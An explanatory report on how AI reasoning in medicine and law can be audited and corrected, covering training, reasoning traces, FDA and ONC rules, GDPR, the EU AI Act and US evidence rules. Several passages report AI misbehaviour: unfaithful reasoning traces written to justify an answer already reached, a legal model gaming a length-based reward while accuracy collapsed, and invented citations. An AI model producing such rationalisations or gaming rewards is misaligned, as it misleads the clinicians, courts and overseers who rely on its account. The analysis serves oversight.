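# Auditing and correcting the reasoning of AI models in medicine and law

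## Why medicine and law need reasoning that can be checked and corrected

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text and then writes its own. Doctors and patients use these models to suggest diagnoses, interpret test results and plan treatment. Lawyers use them to review contracts, summarise statutes and find cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an early 2026 figure of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about their health, and a survey of over 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians.

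Current models usually give reasons with their answers, but no programmer wrote those reasons down as rules. The model learned in training how to get from facts to a conclusion, and this is usually called learned reasoning. A doctor who doubts an ordinary dosing calculator can look up its formula, but learned reasoning has no such formula. This raises problems of auditability and controllability. Auditability is how far an outsider can establish what a conclusion rested on and whether that basis was sound. Controllability is how far a person can correct the reasoning and have the correction take effect, in the current case and in later ones.

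### How a language model comes to reason

The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers give the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights until it predicts well how a text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including a case report or a judgment, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions properly.

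In post-training, developers first show the model worked examples, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer, and adjust its weights to make such responses more likely (supervised fine-tuning). Then the model produces responses and receives feedback on them. In one form of feedback, people compare several responses to the same question and mark the best one. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, describes the standard procedure, in which a second, smaller network called a reward model learns to predict those human judgements, and the developers then adjust the language model towards responses that score highly. In another form, a program rather than a person checks whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right, or whether a piece of code works, and the model receives a reward if so.

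Few developers disclose how they train their reasoning models, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents and releases every stage of a reasoning model's development. The researchers pretrained the larger version on about 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments), then on 100 billion more from selected material. They then fine-tuned it on synthetic examples with long stretches of reasoning, trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, and applied reinforcement learning. These last three stages, known as post-training, took nine of the roughly 56 days the whole process required. The post-training data targeted mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, so a hospital that adopted such a model would rely on habits of explicit reasoning that the model had learned largely from other kinds of problems.

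A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes on the way to its answer. Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reach a better answer because each new fragment depends on the text before it. But the trace is itself output, not a log of the computation inside the network. And as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, training that rewards only the final answer reinforces any trace that ends in a correct answer, whether its steps are good or bad.

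### A correct score from faulty steps

Atrial fibrillation, the most common heart rhythm disorder, raises the risk of stroke four- to fivefold. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but can cause bleeding, so doctors estimate a patient's stroke risk before prescribing them. The standard tool is the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* (Askarinejad, Lane and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules: a patient gets one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an age of 75 or more and for an earlier stroke or similar clot. The 2023 American guideline recommends an anticoagulant for men who score 2 or more and calls it reasonable for men who score 1. Europe's 2024 guideline drops the point for sex, which does not change men's scores.

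*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes auditing AI reasoning through a network of independent checkers, applies the score to a 58-year-old man. He weighs 85 kg, and his creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is 1.4 mg/dL. His notes record hypertension and type 2 diabetes, and rule out heart failure, earlier stroke and vascular disease. The correct score is 2.

One trace applies the eight rules in turn. The patient is under 65, so neither age rule adds a point. Hypertension and diabetes, both recorded in the notes, add one point each. Heart failure, stroke, vascular disease and sex add nothing. The total is 2, and the trace recommends anticoagulation.

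In the other trace, the model starts applying the rule for patients aged 75 and over by comparing 75 with the man's weight. It then switches to his creatinine and gives no points because 1.4 is less than 75. It skips the rule for ages 65 to 74. For hypertension, it ignores the plain statement in the notes and gives one point after inferring from the creatinine that he has kidney disease and therefore probably high blood pressure. It reads diabetes correctly from the notes and adds another point. It combines the rules for vascular disease and sex into one and gives no points. The total is again 2, and the recommendation is the same.

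Each error happens to yield the right number of points for this man, so strictly none of them offsets another, although Huang and colleagues describe them as cancelling out. Repeating the same faulty steps for other patients gives the following scores.

| Patient | Correct score | Score from the faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 | 2 |
| Creatinine 0.9 instead of 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Age 75 instead of 58 | 4 | 2 |
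| Age 75, creatinine 0.9, no hypertension or diabetes | 2 | 0 |

Creatinine is not part of the real score, yet a normal value removes the faulty trace's only basis for counting hypertension and weakens the advice from "recommended" to "reasonable". Changing the age produces a larger error that is harder to notice, because 4 and 2 are both above the treatment threshold and a reviewer who looked only at the recommendation would pass the trace again. In the last row, a man who should receive an anticoagulant scores zero and does not get one. The example is invented and does not show how often real models make such errors, but it does show why a test set of patients resembling the first man would never expose the fault.

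### What mathematics and code have that these fields lack

Software can check each line of a formal proof or run a program against its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of the recent progress of reasoning systems has been in such formal domains. Parts of medicine and law come close to this, such as the stroke score, which is arithmetic. But whether a frail patient who keeps falling should take the drug is a matter of judgement that no program can check. Law is difficult, according to *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), because interpretation varies by jurisdiction, documents are very long, and conclusions must rest on authoritative sources.

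Some researchers are trying to build a checker for legal reasoning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training models to translate law into formal logic, with a verification program supplying the reward. But the test cases come from legal commentary and worked examples, so human experts have settled what the law means before the program runs. This could work well for rules with a settled reading, but it would be less useful where the parties dispute the reading.

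Training a model with a crude substitute for a checker can make its answers worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a model for surface features of lawyerly writing, including length. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on yes/no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell because the responses grew until they left no room for the line with the answer, not because the model's legal knowledge got worse. Checking only the outcome also has limits. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared two rewards for a small model, one for predicting the court's final order and one for the quality of its reasoning trace. Rewarding the trace raised the quality score from 4.02 to 4.77, while rewarding the order raised it to 4.31. Rewarding the trace also produced more correct orders. A language model did the grading in both cases, so the gain is only as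 reliable as that model's knowledge of law.

Waiting to see what happens also seldom shows whether a decision was right. *Comparison of Clinical Outcomes Among Patients With Atrial Fibrillation or Atrial Flutter* found about 2.3 strokes per 100 person-years among patients with atrial fibrillation and a score of 2. A doctor who wrongly withholds the drug from one such patient will therefore most likely see no stroke that year. A badly drafted contract clause can go unnoticed until a dispute arises, and if the parties settle, no court rules on it.

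Experts do not supply a single standard either. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, a collection of health conversations in which physicians judged whether a model's response met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Specifying cases better might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

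Finally, patients need reasons to decide sensibly whether to accept a treatment, and losing parties need them to decide whether to appeal. The professionals who advise them need reasons too. In one case in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most of the human analysts had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and offered no evidence for the diagnosis. A physician who acted on that answer would risk being wrong, but ignoring it could mean missing the disease.

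### Five properties of reasoning that people can check and correct

Someone who has to answer for a model's conclusion needs five things:

- A kept record: the hospital, firm or court stores the trace with the question, the documents and the version of the model.
- Legible reasons: a qualified reader can follow the trace from the facts to the conclusion.
- Sound reasons: the steps are true to the facts, and each follows from what precedes it under medical or legal standards.
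- Faithful reasons: the trace reflects what actually determined the answer.
- Correction that takes effect: when a person puts a step right, the conclusion responds, and the same error does not return in later cases.

Reasoning that has one of these properties may lack another. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced text that mixed languages and ran in loops, so its developers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand curated examples. A hospital could archive every word of such a trace and its doctors still couldn't follow it. *Ministral 3* (2026) also describes removing repetitive, badly formatted and language-switching traces from the training data, so legibility depends partly on what a developer chooses to train for. Conversely, a chat window can show a clear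 explanation that is lost when the user closes the page.

A model's reasoning can be easy to follow and still be unsound. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a urological case in which a model made plausible remarks about a narrowed urinary opening and discomfort that would pass by itself, then offered reassurance and advised no further imaging. A physician marked the advice as misdirected. The model should have considered an assessment of the urine stream, a voiding diary, possible surgery and follow-up imaging. Its reasoning trace contained no support for the claims on which the advice depended.

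A reasoning trace is sound if it agrees with the patient's chart, the guideline or the statute, and an expert can judge this by reading it. A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which reading alone cannot establish. The faulty stroke trace may be entirely faithful, if the model really did derive hypertension from creatinine. In the clean trace, the model may have arrived at 2 because that score is common in similar examples and then written out eight rules to match, which would make the trace unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares the problem to a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium, and who scores well until a case depends on a subtle heart tracing. In the paper's tests of six models, removing a cited clinical concept from the question changed the answer only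 23.3% of the time.

Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the diagnoses and reasoning of ten models across 3,033 combinations of case and model, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two scores. The study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching, which seems too strong. The reasoning score measured agreement with an expert panel, which is close to measuring soundness, and a model that reached the diagnosis by pattern-matching and then wrote a textbook justification would do well on both scores. The correlation does suggest that bad reasons behind right diagnoses were uncommon in those cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is more careful, because it separates evaluating the reasoning a response expresses from the question of what process produced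 the response.

A model may also reason soundly and still give a wrong answer. For *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., 2026), physicians annotated 200 traces from 40 rare cases. The paper reports a mismatch of 68.6%, in which the correct diagnosis appeared in the trace but not in the final answer. If a correct step in the trace can leave the answer unchanged, a doctor who corrects a wrong step can't be sure that the answer will change to match.

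Supplying the correct fact may not be enough either, because a model can recite a fact and still fail to apply it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested models that newer ones have since replaced. One of its examples concerns a woman with severe kidney impairment who takes a full dose of metformin, a diabetes drug that is dangerous in her condition. The models averaged 92% accuracy on direct questions about facts of this kind, but only 25% on tasks that required applying them.

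A correction that works for one patient may not help the next, because the doctor's message changes the model's input but not its weights. Developers usually update deployed models by further fine-tuning or by connecting them to external databases, so the correction reaches later patients only if someone includes it in the fine-tuning or adds it to a database. A hospital can also control a model's prescriptions effectively without good reasoning from the model. For example, it can install a filter that blocks metformin for patients whose kidney function is below a set level. The filter will stop the prescription every time, regardless of what the reasoning trace contains or whether anyone can read it.

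## What regulators of clinical software require

The European Union has a dedicated AI statute, the AI Act, but the main federal rules for clinical software in the United States come from older law on medical devices and electronic health records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and software counts as a device if its developer intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. That definition would cover almost any program that advises a doctor, but in December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, which comes close to a legal requirement that the software be auditable.

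### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
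4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so to decide about a patient without relying primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document that the agency revised in January, explains how it applies the criteria for exempting software from regulation as a device. The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A language model that reads a radiologist's written report can therefore be exempt, while one that analyses the scan itself cannot. Under the third criterion, software is a device if it advises patients or their carers, or if it replaces or directs a professional's judgement.

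The FDA's examples from heart and stroke care show how small differences change the result.

| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Reads a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a monitoring report and ranks the treatment options | Meets criterion 3, so exempt if it meets the others |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Gives a single output, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
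| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Diagnoses atrial fibrillation from five successive heartbeat intervals | Device, because it analyses a pattern and gives a specific diagnosis |
| Uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to decide whether to start a particular drug | Device, because it gives a specific directive in an urgent situation |

The second row shows the main change of 2026. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read criterion 3 as requiring a list of options, so a tool that gave one specific answer failed. According to the law firm Covington, developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA has kept its reading of the statute, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. A tool may now recommend a particular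 antibiotic, or name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

Covington points out that the FDA does not define when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. This matters for learned reasoning because the model itself will often rule out the alternatives. If it wrongly rules out a second diagnosis, the doctor sees one confident answer without the list of alternatives that might have prompted a second look.

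The first three criteria do little to require the five properties that checkable reasoning needs. Criterion 2 relates to soundness, because the FDA expects information such as studies and guidelines to be accurate, reliable and supported by evidence. Criterion 3 provides a weak form of correction by leaving a professional free to overrule the advice.

### What a developer has to disclose

For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians four things, though a developer may use another approach that achieves the same end:

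- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

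The explanation should be in plain language, even if the software is complex or proprietary. The 2026 revision emphasizes usability more, and recommends that developers first show the information that matters most for the decision and keep further detail available.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's data match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected data were missing. The software in another example, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails. The decision is not urgent, and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reported summary results. But the clinician cannot tell which information the software took from the record, whether the training and validation cases were independent and representative,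 or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The developer of a large language model would probably struggle to answer the same objections. The developer of the mammogram tool could publish a breakdown of its 100,000 cases by site, breast density and ethnicity. A model trained on trillions of words has no comparable list of patients, although its developer could describe the clinical cases used to validate it. It is unclear whether that would be enough. The FDA includes AI among the methods a developer might describe, but Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria, or how the agency will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

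Criterion 4 requires legible reasons more clearly than it requires any other property. It also supports soundness, since a clinician who knows the inputs, sources and validation results can look for mistakes. It does not require anyone to keep a record of the individual case. A clinician can reject the advice, but the developer does not have to make the software respond when a clinician corrects a step, or avoid the same error with the next patient.

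### Time pressure and automation bias

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet criterion 4, however good its explanation, because reviewing the basis of a recommendation takes time. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device for this reason, and also because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive. In 2022 the agency had placed the time limit under criterion 3, and critics said the wording of the statute gave no basis for this. A National Law Review analysis found that the version of 6 January 2026, which moved the limit to criterion 4, still contained some of the old language. The FDA reissued the guidance with a correction on 29 January. According to Covington, the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

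The FDA still does not define "time-critical", but its examples give some idea of what it means. Estimating a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant leaves time for review, while predicting death during the operation from near real-time measurements does not. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it will regulate software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury.

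The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA expects this bias to get worse under time pressure, and it also considers how automated the software is. But a doctor with plenty of time may still accept a well-written recommendation without checking it. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no limit on how often clinicians in those tests may accept a wrong answer.

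### Whether an unfaithful trace could pass

Suppose the clean trace in the stroke example is unfaithful, because the model reached the score first and wrote the steps to match. The software still displays the man's age, hypertension and diabetes, names the guideline, and states that no data are missing. A doctor can check every step against the chart in a minute or two. The doctor's decision then rests on the chart and the guideline, as Congress wanted. The unfaithfulness does no harm for this patient, and one could argue that criterion 4 need not exclude it.

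This argument works less well when the doctor cannot repeat the whole inference. In another of the FDA's examples, software ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. To pass, the software must give the basis of the ranking and identify the studies that best match the patient. A language model could instead rank the drugs by how often they appeared alongside the diagnosis in its training text, then cite well-matched studies to support its first choice. The doctor could read those studies and find them convincing. Nothing in the trace would show that the model would have ranked the drugs the same way without them, or prompt the doctor to ask whether the second drug had equally good evidence.

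Software with an unfaithful reasoning trace fails the FDA's criteria on a strict reading. The agency wants clinicians to know which inputs the software used to generate a recommendation, and it faults the mammogram tool for hiding the variables that influenced its advice. An unfaithful trace misstates what caused the output. However, the FDA does not ask for evidence that the stated causes are the real ones. Software with a fluent but unfaithful trace could do well in both clinical validation, which measures whether the recommendations are good, and usability testing, which can establish whether clinicians understand the explanation.

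The statutory test also depends on what the developer intends. A developer who sincerely offers the trace as an aid to review may not know that it is unfaithful. Exempt software needs no application to the FDA, so the developer usually decides alone whether criterion 4 is met, and no official examines the trace beforehand. In practice, an unfaithful trace could therefore satisfy the criterion. The tests by Bolla and colleagues suggest that this risk is realistic.

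### Devices and planned changes

Software that fails the test can still be sold as a device. Most moderate-risk devices need clearance, which requires the developer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires stronger evidence. The FDA chooses not to enforce these requirements for some low-risk software. Unlike the exemption, review lets an outsider examine the developer's evidence before patients are exposed. But that evidence mainly concerns whether the device is safe and effective, so it is more useful for judging the outputs than the reasoning behind them.

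Clearance covers the product the FDA reviewed. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, which is a burden for developers who fine-tune a model regularly. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

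Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan has three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together. The modifications must not change the device's intended use.

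Doctors might notice that a cleared model recommends metformin to patients with severe kidney impairment. If the developer's plan covers retraining on kidney cases, the developer can fine-tune the model, run the agreed tests and release the new version. The developer may need a new submission first if the plan covers only adapting the model to new record formats. A plan can therefore allow a correction to reach later patients, and the developer must document the changes, which helps show which version produced a given answer. But no rule requires a developer to have a plan or to use it whenever a doctor reports an error. An update could also pass with faulty steps like those in the stroke example if the tests score only final answers.

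The FDA has not yet settled how these rules apply to generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

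### Disclosure through health record certification

Separate rules apply to electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive decision support. The rule's definition, given in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), covers technology that supports decisions using relationships derived from training or example data. That is broad enough to include a language model that recommends treatments.

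Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers such a tool have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its purpose, intended population, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers also have to apply risk management to these tools.

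Like the label on a medicine, the attributes document the tool and help a hospital judge whether its outputs are likely to be sound for its own patients. They do not explain why the tool made a particular recommendation, so HTI-1 does not require a legible or faithful trace of its reasoning, or a record of the individual case. Risk management may lead a developer to fix a recurring error, but a doctor who reports an error has no guarantee that it will be fixed.

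In December 2025 ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all the requirements for these AI "model cards". The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes the model card requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic, the source attributes and the risk management requirement both end on 28 December 2026. After that date the certification programme will require none of the five properties for predictive tools.

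ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This objection seems right, because details such as funding and training data matter most before a hospital installs a tool.

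ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak, since many decision support tools fall outside device review. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the gap when it concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for these tools. A tool exempt under section 520(o)(1)(E) must still meet criterion 4, and the FDA's list for that criterion includes training data and validation results. But hospitals lose a standard set of disclosures that certification had made enforceable.

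Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to log every alert that staff override and every output they reverse. Figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance, suggest why such logs matter. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and clinician review raised the share to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are public only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them. They show how often people changed the result. To find out which step in the AI's reasoning was wrong, a hospital would also have to require the vendor to store the trace, the inputs and the model version for each case.

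## What courts, lawyers and data protection law require

Courts normally have to give the parties reasons for a decision, because the loser has to obey it. Juries are the main exception. In the United States, a federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state findings of fact and conclusions of law. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasons as part of a fair trial.

The duty to give reasons exists partly to support appeals. Someone who wants to appeal has to identify a mistake, such as a misread clause or the wrong legal test, and can't do that if the court announces only who won. Reasons also help later courts treat similar cases alike, because a bare result doesn't show which facts mattered. When a judge has to name the statute or precedent behind a decision, others can look it up and check whether it supports the conclusion.

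The requirements for AI are spread across privacy law, the EU's AI Act, rules of evidence and lawyers' professional duties, each of which binds different people.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers software that processes personal data, which includes almost every clinical tool and many legal ones. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. These decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Article 15 entitles the person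 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A hospital might try to avoid all this by having an employee sign off on each of the software's recommendations. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on EU law, made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked for the factors and their weights. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

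The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

It is unclear how far this ruling reaches beyond credit scoring. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it depends on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A clinic would closely resemble those banks if it turned away nearly every patient whom an outside company's model ranked low, but not if its doctors often departed from the ranking. A log of how often staff change the result, like the one from the Medicare pilot in Texas, would therefore be useful evidence for either side.

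The CJEU ruled on what counts as an explanation in a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit company's automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, contrary to the assessment the operator had used.

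An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU took a different approach:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language.
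- The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.
- A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- For a credit profile, a court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

The company also cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access in such cases.

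A language model's full reasoning trace would probably be too long to meet this standard. A short summary could meet it, but only if faithful, because an invented rationale does not describe the procedure actually applied. Explaining what would have changed the result may suit language models better. A hospital can change the patient's age, run the model again and report whether the recommendation changes, without examining the network. It would have to repeat the run several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

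The Austrian court asked whether the person must receive enough information to check that the decision really rested on the stated logic. The CJEU's answer does not require this. The ruling gives people a right to a true explanation, but they mostly depend on a regulator or court to find out whether they have received one.

### The AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to people affected by a decision, while the AI Act mainly regulates how developers build AI systems and organisations use them. Most of the Act's relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. EU device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists particular uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients, decisions by public authorities on eligibility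 for health services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance.

For the courts, the high-risk list covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which is relevant to *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, a commentary on AI in arbitration by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk, and neither is a tool that a law firm uses to draft its own arguments.

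Four articles of the EU AI Act apply most directly to reasoning. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and other provisions require developers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies some of what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for medical or legal reasoning. A hospital's log could therefore record when staff used a model but not the model's reasoning trace.

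Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a system that explains very little could still comply.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limitations, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. They can therefore correct a decision, but the Act does not require the model to respond when they correct one of its steps.

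Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a litigant could use it even if a judge made the final decision with help from AI. But Article 86 covers only the listed uses. A patient misdiagnosed by a high-risk medical device has no right to an explanation under Article 86 unless the device also falls under one of those uses, such as emergency triage.

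The duties for high-risk AI, including those in Articles 12 to 14, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including uses in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### AI output as evidence in American courts

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision. But its courts control what a jury may hear, which can force someone to defend an AI system's reasoning in public. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. An expert who uses AI must meet the same standard.

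The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which advises the federal judiciary, a witness might have just "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such evidence. The rule against hearsay probably does not help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and a lawyer cannot cross-examine a program.

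The committee therefore drafted Rule 707, which would apply the four conditions of Rule 702 to the program's output. Public comment on the draft ended in February 2026. Some commentators saw no current problem for the rule to fix. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that unexplained AI evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

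In May the committee revised the draft. It now refers to artificial intelligence and requires notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee did not recommend adopting the rule, and in June its parent committee sent it back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that, as of August, a small conference on the draft was due in the autumn and the American Bar Association (ABA) opposed the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

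Commentators also disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. Those who said no argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable. But a system with faulty steps, like those in the stroke example, could still pass such tests. An expert who had to explain how the system reached a particular result would be more likely to notice the faulty steps. However, probably no expert could give a complete explanation of that kind for a large language model.

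### Lawyers' duties and invented citations

Rule 707 would not cover arguments that lawyers write with AI. Those fall under professional conduct rules, which the ABA interpreted for generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whom to discipline. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and cannot do, but they do not have to become AI experts. They also need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs.

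How thoroughly a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. This is practical, but a sample mostly exposes common errors and may miss an unusual clause that the program consistently misreads. For court filings, however, lawyers must check the citations and legal analysis and correct any errors.

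Many fail to do so. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had more than tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). Some of the growth may reflect judges and opponents looking harder, and the database omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

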